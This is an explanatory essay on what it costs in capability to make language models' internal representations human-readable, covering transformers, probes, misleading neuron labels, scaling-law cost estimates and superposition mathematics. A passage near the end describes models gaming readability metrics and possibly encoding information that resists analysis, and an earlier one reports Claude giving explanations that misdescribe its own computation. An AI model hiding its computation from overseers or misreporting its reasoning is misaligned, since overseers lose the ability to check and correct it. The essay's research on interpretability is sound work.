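# The Capability Cost of Making a Model's Internal Representations Human-Readable

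## What it means for a model's representations to be readable

A large language model is a neural network that turns words into lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the final list to predict the next word. Training, rather than a designer, determines the numbers in between, and they can be useful for prediction even if people can't understand them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute, mostly take a trained network and try to work out what its numbers mean. A developer could instead build or train the network so that it has to use numbers people can understand. It is an open question how much less capable such a network would be, and whether competing developers would accept the loss.

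People want to require readable representations because behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one, and because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) notes, a model's outputs can hide its intentions. An overseer who could read the numbers a model computes between input and output would have a second source of evidence and a place to intervene.

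### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. This section uses the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as an example. To give a sense of scale, it uses the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. Each token has its own vector, an ordered list of 2,880 numbers that the model learned in training. The sentence enters the network as a sequence of these vectors, one for each of its tokens.

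Then 36 layers revise the row. A layer adds to each vector and never overwrites it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer computes

new = old + attention(old) + MLP(old + attention(old))

Attention moves information between positions. At the final "is", each of a layer's attention heads scores the positions up to that point for relevance and adds in a weighted mix of their contents. This can bring information from "Dallas" and "capital" to the position where the model makes its prediction. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and does much of the transforming of information and recall of facts. Its classic form is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ multiplies the vector h, a simple function σ acts on each resulting number separately (for instance by turning negatives into zero), and W₂ maps the result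 back to the size of the residual stream.

Each number σ outputs is a neuron, which "fires" when its value is large. The entries of the matrices are weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the neurons' values change with each input. The model has 116.8 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses about 5.1 billion parameters for any one token.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the resulting 201,088 scores into probabilities, and a well-trained model should give "Austin" most of the probability. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sentence and runs the network again on the longer text. The new position starts from the chosen token's vector, though attention can draw on what the network computed at earlier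 positions.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. The loss is measured in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats; at one quarter, the loss would be 1.39 nats.

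Many recent models also write text for their own use before answering, called the chain of thought. Because every token goes back in as input, a model that has written "Dallas is in Texas" can build on that step. OpenAI keeps the chain of thought in a channel separate from the answer. The chain of thought can be long. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

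### The definition

A representation is the set of numbers that one part of a model computes for an input and passes to another part, such as the residual stream at one position or the activations of one MLP's neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Sometimes one neuron tracks one feature, but often a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons, and a single neuron takes part in several unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

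Neurons are still more useful for interpreting a model than researchers long assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to about 200 MLP neurons. This list was as short as the one they got from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a representation into candidate features. A short list leaves less to interpret, but someone still has to work out what each entry means.

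A representation is readable if a person can say what it stands for and that account predicts what the model does with it. The closest formal equivalent is in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs. It defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description in ordinary language, and requires that the variable's stated contribution to an output match, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the variable. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) similarly requires that an intermediate state mean something to people and that altering it change what follows.

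Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active on the way to the answer "Austin" (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features count as readable because the explanation that they represent the state, and that the model uses them to find the capital, predicted this result before anyone had run the experiment.

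Readability under this definition depends on the reader. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) formally defines interpretability relative to a particular user, and *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) proposes a practical test of whether that user can predict the system's outputs, which a chemist may be able to do when a lawyer can't. Readability also comes in degrees, since an account can predict well on most inputs and badly on the rest. Some representations may have no readable account at all. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently across many contexts but that people have no word for. If such concepts help the network perform its task, a network that has to do without them will lose some capability.

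### Labels, probes and explanations after the fact

Three things can be mistaken for readability. One is a readable label on a mechanism that remains unreadable. In 2023 OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to label some 300,000 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL with short descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 labels from those GPT-4 had scored highest. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and half of the phrases that made them fire fell outside the labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not fire on a mention of Thursday but did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

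The scoring method explains how such labels got high marks. GPT-4's score was based on ten excerpts, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts will almost never include "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed. Huang and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour through the neurons. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's value with the value it takes for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

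A label can also be incomplete, which is harder to catch. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Even if the variable's effect on the output is calculated exactly, its name can mislead anyone who relies on it.

A second thing that can be mistaken for readability is information that an outsider can extract but the model does not use. The usual way to extract it is with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's representations as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a probe that learns to tell from the first-layer values of a translation model whether the input was English or French. If the probe succeeds, those values contain that information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that people conflate when they speak of representation: a state may carry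 information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. A successful probe is relevant to the first three but does not show that the system uses the information.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, show that a probe can extract information largely from features the model doesn't use to choose its next token. They trained a probe for toxic text on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's next token. Removing the features that affected only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that affected only the output changed the token every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

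The result partly reflects how the researchers sorted the features, because they had already set aside those that fed both the probe's score and the next token. When they removed that shared group, the score collapsed and the token changed in 38% of cases. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the token in a quarter of cases. The experiment also looked only one token ahead, so the toxicity features may matter later in a text. Still, the "toxic" signal that the probe read did not govern the next word.

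The last of the three is a plausible explanation written after the answer. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation is clear, but it describes a different computation. Reasoning written before an answer can also misdescribe the computation. Claude claimed to have calculated a cosine that it could not easily work out, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. Its written steps for the square root of 0.64 did match its internal ones. Anthropic says its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, so the missing trace is weaker evidence than the match.

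### A neuron with two meanings

Suppose a neuron fires on both French text and chess notation. A reader who trusts the label "French" will wrongly expect that switching the neuron off won't affect how the model handles a chess column. With the label "French or chess notation", the reader can predict that the model will get worse at both kinds of text and at nothing else. But the reader still can't predict what happens if someone forces the neuron to fire in the middle of an English recipe, or which of the two meanings later layers will act on. That requires the other neurons that distinguish the two cases, so the neuron is partly readable alone and more readable together with them. The definition allows a representation to have two meanings, though every extra meaning makes the account longer and its predictions vaguer.

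Neurons in real models range from almost fully interpretable to practically impossible to interpret. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons for French in the Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes. Setting one such neuron to zero in a model with 70 million parameters raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, so a correct account of one neuron may explain very little of what a large model does with French. A French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French, which could be a second meaning or part of what "French" means to the network. The researchers thought it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has a single meaning, because someone would have to define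 French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

By contrast, a neuron in the smallest model fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to fragments of German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those responses would have concluded that the neuron detected German. No description short enough to be useful would predict its effects, but such neurons can be informative as a group. In a larger Pythia model, the summed activations of three of them identified the phrase "social security" almost perfectly.

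### Constraining a model and reading it afterwards

Probes, labels and sparse autoencoders are tools for reading a model that has finished training. They don't change its weights or computation, so they cannot make it less capable, but their readings may be wrong. A readability constraint is a rule of architecture or training that makes the model itself use readable representations. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by whether the readable part is used to compute the output, so that changing it changes the output. By that standard, a reading tool becomes a constraint when a developer makes the model use the tool's output in its computation.

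Making representations readable can lower capability only if it constrains the network. Among all the networks an architecture allows, the best one with readable representations may match the loss of the best overall but cannot have a lower loss, because it is itself one of those networks. Training does not reliably find the best network with or without the constraint, so the size and even the direction of the gap in practice must be measured by experiment. Gao and colleagues call the possible loss of capability an "alignment tax". They also count as constrained the hybrid designs that let some information bypass the readable part, which regain performance by giving up some transparency.

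Developers can apply a constraint in three places. The first is the neurons and weights. Developers can, for example, force most weights to zero or let only a few neurons fire at once, so that each part has few connections to trace. This doesn't fix in advance what the model represents, so people have to work out the meanings afterwards. Barez and colleagues suggest that leaving this open may suit safety work, where the dangerous feature may be one that nobody thought to list.

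The constraint can instead apply to a concept layer, a stage inside the network whose entries are named before training. In the Dallas example, the layer would have an entry for Texas, and the prediction would have to go through it. As with "sports", the names can still turn out to be incomplete. The model also performs worse if the list leaves out a concept the task needs.

The remaining place to require readability is the model's written reasoning. This requires work that takes several steps to pass through text that a person can follow, and the text to contribute to the answer in the way it appears to. The model would write that Dallas is in Texas before answering "Austin", but the 36 layers of arithmetic behind each word could stay as opaque as before.

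## How the cost of readability can be measured

To measure how much a readability constraint reduces a model's capability, researchers train one model with the constraint and one without it, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the two. They can report the result as a difference in loss or task scores, as a multiple of training compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training), or as a curve of capability against readability. Each of these measures leaves out some information. Plotting the curve also requires a numerical measure of readability, and no good one exists.

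### The loss gap at equal compute

The simplest measure is the difference in loss between a model constrained to be readable and an unconstrained model trained with the same compute. If the unconstrained model reaches 2.69 nats and the constrained one 2.71, the gap is 0.02 nats. Researchers can measure this gap even on models too small to do anything useful.

Loss is an average, so a gap of 0.02 nats could mean that the constrained model is slightly worse on every token, or that it is just as good on 99 tokens in 100 and 2 nats worse on the other one. On that token, it gives the right answer about a seventh of the probability that the unconstrained model does. If a proof or a program depends on those rare tokens, the constrained model is much less capable even though the gap in loss is small.

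"Equal compute" also needs to be defined. A network whose weights are mostly zero needs fewer multiplications, but Gao, Meng and colleagues note that such networks often run inefficiently on current hardware. A comparison that counts only the necessary multiplications will therefore make these networks look more efficient than they are in practice.

The gap also reflects differences in training methods, because developers have spent years tuning how they train ordinary transformers and are still learning how to train constrained models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI say that their training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive and that they see considerable room for improvement. Some of the gap they measured may therefore come from the method rather than the constraint.

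### Converting the gap into compute

It is hard to say whether 0.02 nats is a lot. A multiple of training compute is easier to judge, because developers know what compute costs them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines such a multiple for improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. If a model trained with compute C has the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform as well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

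The cost of readability is the same ratio with the roles reversed: C is the compute of the unconstrained model, and C′ is what the constrained model needs to match it. Researchers can seldom afford to train the larger model. Sometimes they can still set a lower bound. If an unconstrained model beats a constrained one that used ten times its compute, the cost at that scale is more than tenfold. Otherwise they estimate C′ from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs:

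loss = E + k × C^(−f)

E is the floor, the loss that remains however much compute a developer spends, because text is partly unpredictable. A well-known 2022 study of DeepMind's model Chinchilla put it at 1.69 nats. The rest is the reducible loss. Multiplying compute by m divides the reducible loss by m^f. A constrained model whose reducible loss is higher by a fraction d therefore needs about

m = (1 + d)^(1/f)

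times the compute, provided its own reducible loss falls at a similar rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives Chinchilla's exponent f as 0.155 to 0.178. When the reducible loss is 1.0, a gap of 0.02 nats is 2% of it and costs 1.12 to 1.14 times the compute. Once better models have brought the reducible loss down to 0.5, the same 0.02 nats is 4% and costs 1.25 to 1.29 times.

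A fixed loss gap in nats therefore means a growing gap in compute. If the loss gap never shrank, the constrained model would have a higher minimum loss, and no amount of compute would let it match the unconstrained model once that model's reducible loss fell below 0.02 nats.

The result depends heavily on pairing the exponent with the right kind of loss. Many papers quote an exponent of about 0.05. According to the survey of scaling studies in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all of them get that value when they fit a curve with no floor, so it describes total loss. Applying it to reducible loss turns 2% into 1.02^20, or about 1.5 times the compute, and 4% into about 2.2 times. Both figures are far too high, while the two consistent methods roughly agree:

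| Method | Exponent | Cost of 0.02 nats at reducible loss 1.0 | Cost of 0.02 nats at reducible loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, Chinchilla exponents | 0.155–0.178 | 1.12–1.14× | 1.25–1.29× |
| Total loss, no floor in the fit | 0.05 | 1.16× | 1.20× |
| Reducible loss with the total-loss exponent (a mismatch) | 0.05 | 1.49× | 2.19× |

The floor is an estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor, the tuning of training settings and the choice of dataset as the main sources of uncertainty in its extrapolations. If the true floor were 0.2 nats higher than assumed, a reducible loss of 0.5 would be 0.3, and 0.02 nats would be nearly 7% of it instead of 4%.

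Even a well-estimated multiple covers only training compute. Davidson and colleagues leave out human labour and count the cost of running the model separately. The improvements they studied left that cost unchanged in some cases and raised it about a hundredfold in others. A model that has to write out its reasoning needs extra compute mostly when it runs, which some researchers call a monitorability tax. The multiple also holds only at the scale where it was measured, and finding a trend takes a series of models, like those behind Guide Labs' scaling curves for models with named concepts.

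### The gap on tasks

Task scores are closer to what users care about, but they depend on which tasks a researcher picks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model on human examples and preferences improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would. On some other language tests the gain was equivalent to more than 130 times the compute, and on many more there was no gain. The effect of a readability constraint could be just as uneven, small on general knowledge and severe on arithmetic, and an average would hide that difference. Two models with very different abilities can also score alike if a test is too easy or too hard for both.

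### The frontier curve

Developers can usually vary how strict a constraint is, for example by forcing half of a model's weights to zero or nearly all of them. Researchers can then plot each resulting model's capability against its readability. The models that no other model beats on both measures form a frontier. Tightening the constraint moves a developer along this frontier, while a better method or a larger model can push the whole frontier outward. Researchers can't distinguish these two changes by comparing only two models.

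Some famous frontier curves are not based on measurements. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticises a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. She points out that the chart was not made from data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be fair. Even curves based on real data should be read with caution, because they show only the best readable models that researchers have found so far, and better ones may exist.

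### When a restriction must cost accuracy

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) work out when a restriction has to cost accuracy. They don't define interpretability. They suppose that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable, and ask what happens to a learner who may choose only from those. The learner's error on new cases has two parts:

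error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set, and restricting the set can never lower it. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model with limited data, since the learner may pick one that fits chance patterns in the sample. Restricting the set can reduce estimation error because it can leave fewer models that fit such patterns.

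Suppose the best unrestricted model has an error of 5% and the best interpretable one 8%. With little data, the unrestricted learner might reach 12% and the restricted one 10%, so the restriction would improve accuracy. With a thousand times more data, both would come close to their best, and the restriction would add about three percentage points of error. With plentiful data, a restriction reduces accuracy whenever the permitted set excludes the best models. With scarce data, it can be harmless or even helpful, though not always. When the unrestricted set contains a nearly perfect model, the unrestricted learner's estimation error can shrink much faster than usual as data accumulates, which may eliminate the restricted learner's advantage.

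A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". A person can read such a rule, but no efficient method can reliably learn rules in this form unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. The learner can instead express the rule as a long list of clauses of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. Learning the list takes more examples but far less computation. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 8 million possible clauses, so the result may predict perfectly and still be too long for anyone to follow. In this example, the readable rule can in principle be just as accurate, but a learner with limited computing time may never find it.

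### Many good models

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that many models often predict about equally well on the same dataset, and that a large and varied collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She calls this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of one killing.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the argument more precise in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is divided into neighbourhoods that don't overlap, each then contains at least one simple model, so a set that fits more neighbourhoods has more models that are both simple and accurate. Noise in the data helps to make the set large. If chance partly decides who repays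 a loan, a complicated model will fit accidents in the records, so the analyst has to use simpler models, and a larger share of those come close to the best result.

The main example is a set of credit records with 23 features per applicant, which the scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining opaque models. Seven kinds of model predicted defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, each with an uncertainty of about two points. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%. An interpretable model that adds up a few sub-scores was the most accurate, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%.

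Readability can also raise accuracy in a way that none of the four measures captures. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, find errors in the data and correct them. A comparison that gives both models the same data excludes this benefit.

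### From tables to language

Rudin limits her claim mainly to structured data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of late payments. A language model starts from tokens and has to build its own features. There is some evidence that the claim extends to images, which also lack meaningful columns. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and that are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes such results to show that deep networks for vision have Rashomon sets too. But the comparison happens in a layer added near the end, and the earlier layers that produce its inputs are as opaque as before.

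*Interpretable Machine Learning* also offers a rule of thumb that if very different algorithms perform similarly on a problem, its Rashomon set is probably large. Language does not meet this condition. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that for text and images there are clear winners, including transformers. This removes the main reason to expect a readable language model as good as the best opaque one, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

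The full Chinchilla formula suggests that a readability constraint would not help a model by reducing overfitting. The formula splits the reducible loss into a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the data grows, which roughly correspond to approximation and estimation error. The data part doesn't depend on the size of the model. As far as the formula holds, a smaller model therefore gains nothing from being less able to overfit, and a readability constraint that acts like a cut in size would only increase the loss. This evidence is indirect, because a constraint might not act like a cut in size.

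The loss of capability probably varies across tasks because some are noisier than others. Many continuations of a novel are plausible, but a multiplication has one answer and a program either passes its tests or fails. Rudin and colleagues note that Rashomon sets, the sets of models that perform about equally well, can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without any noise. They can still be large when the categories are easy to tell apart, as with handwritten digits, which almost any method can recognise. Even so, readability is likely to reduce capability most in mathematics and programming, where developers compete hardest. Rudin and colleagues also expect a trade-off whenever someone tries to imitate a model already chosen, so a developer who wants a readable copy of an existing language model should not rely on the argument that a large Rashomon set is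 likely to contain a readable model.

### The weaker axis

Researchers broadly agree on how to compute loss but have no comparable measure of readability. Barez and colleagues point out that different methods have incompatible metrics. For example, researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, and circuit-tracing methods by how much of a behaviour they cover. Gao, Meng and colleagues find that most evaluations of readable designs rely on stand-ins such as sparsity, which do not reliably track what people can understand.

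Circuit size is one stand-in for readability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues count the connections in the smallest part of a model that can do a given task, and call the count "only a proxy for interpretability". The parts of a small circuit can still have several meanings, and the count covers only the tasks researchers chose to test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores single weights instead and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones are interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. Because weights of zero count as trivially interpretable, a model with 99% of its weights at zero would score at least 99% overall even if none of its other weights were interpretable. The score for nonzero weights is therefore the informative one.

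Automated labeling is practical for a whole model, but GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL showed that a wrong description can score well. Careful manual analysis can also mislead. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers explained what small networks do when they learn the mathematical operations known as groups. A second team found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. Since experts needed three attempts to explain small networks, readability scores for large ones should have wide error bars.

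The most direct way to measure readability is to test it with people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a control for each number in a model's representation and asked them to adjust the controls until the output matched a target. People should do this faster and more reliably when they understand what each control does. On artificial data built from known factors, such as a shape's size and position, the task distinguished readable representations from tangled ones much more reliably than the simpler tests in the study. But those datasets had five underlying factors, while gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers at each position in its residual stream. Ross and colleagues also warn against validating such a test by checking whether it predicts success on another artificial task, because that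 shows only that one proxy predicts another.

All of these proxies become less trustworthy once developers train models to score well on them. If training rewards a model for using few connections, the model can send two facts through one connection, with large differences in its value indicating a text's language and small ones its topic. The circuit then becomes smaller but harder to read. If training rewards good automated labels, and the scoring relies mainly on the inputs where a neuron fires most strongly, the neuron can behave simply on those inputs and carry other information when it fires weakly. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever lowers the loss while keeping the score high. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models will learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, for instance by spreading a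 computation over many components.

A model can keep its capability and still score as readable if its representations contain information that the readability measure misses. Without checks for this, a frontier curve will tend to understate how much capability is lost by making a model readable. Researchers can keep some readability tests out of training, as they already do with test data, and check whether people's explanations of a representation predict what happens when someone changes it.

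## Why dense representations can hold more than readable ones

Readable models are usually expected to be weaker because they can hold fewer features. A network with one feature per neuron can hold only as many features as it has neurons, while a network in superposition can hold more because its features have overlapping directions. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on building readability into training, describes a pessimistic case in which a model forced to avoid superposition would probably be less capable for the same compute. The mathematics behind the difference in capacity is solid, but it implies a loss of capability only if language models actually use the extra capacity and developers can't replace it by adding neurons without much more compute.

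### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list x of n feature values. The network compresses this list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed space. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back by measuring how far h points along that feature's direction. The bias b shifts each reading up or down, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x′ and x, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

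The researchers varied sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. Features of language tend to be very sparse. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always present, kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

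A still smaller case shows why both the sparsity and the ReLU matter. Two features, each either 0 or 1, can share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, h is 1, and if only the second is present, h is −1, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. The readout fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as when both are absent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare this with storing the first feature alone and always guessing that the second is absent. If each feature independently has probability p of being present, the expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% its error is a fiftieth as large (0.0002 against 0.01). A purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance,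 however rare the features are.

In larger networks, training has to balance two quantities. If all features matter equally and the network has no ReLU, the loss behaves like

loss ~ Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is interference, the error that arises because overlapping directions make one feature look like a faint trace of another. Without a ReLU, an extra feature never gains enough to pay for its interference. A ReLU removes negative interference at no cost when only one feature is present, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference too.

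The switch to sharing dimensions is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. Each network either left out the second feature, stored it in superposition with the first, or used the dimension for it alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. They found this encouraging because it suggests that a network can be entirely free of superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on large activations was enough to eliminate superposition, but it raised the loss.

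Interference has other drawbacks. Once superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to exploit the overlaps. Overlaps also create connections between unrelated features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example.

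### How many directions fit

A 10,000-dimensional space has at most 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, so a network with one feature per neuron can hold 10,000 features. A network that tolerates slight overlaps between directions, such as cosines of up to 0.1, can hold vastly more. The cosine of the angle between two directions is the usual measure of overlap, and it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

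Random directions are enough to show how many would fit. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√d, which here is 0.01. The chance that its size exceeds some limit ε is at most 2 × exp(−dε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is at most N² × exp(−dε²/2). This stays below one as long as

N < exp(dε²/4)

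With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 25 and N is about 7 × 10¹⁰, or seven million features per dimension. N is very sensitive to the width and the tolerance. At gpt-oss-120b's width of 2,880, the formula guarantees only about 1,300 directions, fewer than the 2,880 that can all be at right angles to each other. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 at the same width increases the number to about 3 trillion.

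These directions are useful only if the network can tell which features are present, and that depends on how many are present at once. Suppose 100 features are present in the 10,000 dimensions, each with strength 1. A readout of one feature also picks up about 0.01, positive or negative, from each of the other 99. These errors partly cancel and come to about √99 × 0.01, or 0.1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same approximation, in which the noise variance is about the number of active features divided by the width.

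A feature that is present then reads as 1 ± 0.1 and an absent one as 0 ± 0.1. If the noise follows a bell curve and the network treats any reading above 0.5 as "present", each absent feature has about a 3 in 10 million chance of a false alarm. Nearly all stored features are absent on any given input, so a network that stores 7 × 10¹⁰ of them would produce about 20,000 false alarms per input, compared with 100 real features. With a million stored features, there would be one false alarm in every three or four inputs. The usable capacity in this example is therefore closer to a hundred features per dimension than to seven million, which is still a hundred times what one feature per neuron allows.

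Guo and colleagues trained the toy network at different widths on 10,000 equally common features to see how many it would keep. Narrow networks dropped some features entirely rather than storing all of them badly, but they always kept more features than they had dimensions. The width needed to keep every feature grew roughly as E × ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at once. The required width therefore grows slowly as rare features are added, but much faster as inputs contain more features at once.

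The requirement is stricter if the readout must work for every combination of features, not just on average. Shi and colleagues report that the width a single linear readout needs then grows nearly as the square of the number of features present, so doubling that number requires about four times the width. For a decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with h, the required width grows only in proportion to the number of features present, apart from a logarithmic factor. But this search takes much more computation than the single matrix multiplication a layer uses to read its input.

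### Computing with features that share neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. To complete the sentence about Dallas, it might combine "the question asks for a capital" with "the state is Texas". If each feature is 0 or 1, one neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). That neuron is readable, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and computing the AND of every pair this way would take that many neurons.

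Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how to detect pairs of features with far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random set of features and set its bias so that it fires when at least two of them are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, they average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons may fire because of other features, but this is rare when few features are present, and averaging reduces its effect. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the general principle that sparse inputs let a model reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations.

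For all pairs of m features, the one-neuron-per-pair method needs about m²/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues' abstract gives about m^(2/3) for their method, and one of their theorems improves this to about √m, in both cases with the inputs already in superposition. They also show that a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which can be huge. If the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons the method needs is proportional to (log m)⁸, and Shi and colleagues put that power at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1 and an assumed value of 1 for the unstated constant, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. The result describes how the two methods grow but doesn't establish a saving at realistic sizes.

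Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how far sharing can go. They consider an architecture whose weights determine which list of m′ ANDs it computes. The same m′ outputs can come in m′! different orders, so the weights must contain at least about m′ log m′ bits to specify one. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers with n × n weights each, then n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Turned around, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons that is about 11 million if the constant is 1, against 10,000 with one concept per neuron. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. Because the constants are unknown, the growth rates are more informative than the absolute numbers:

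| Task | Neurons needed grow as | Increase when features go from 1 million to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Storing features in superposition | log m′ | 1.3× |
| Computing in superposition, lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | 11.5× |
| Computing in superposition, known construction | √m′ × log m′ | 13.3× |
| Computing with one concept per neuron | m′ | 100× |

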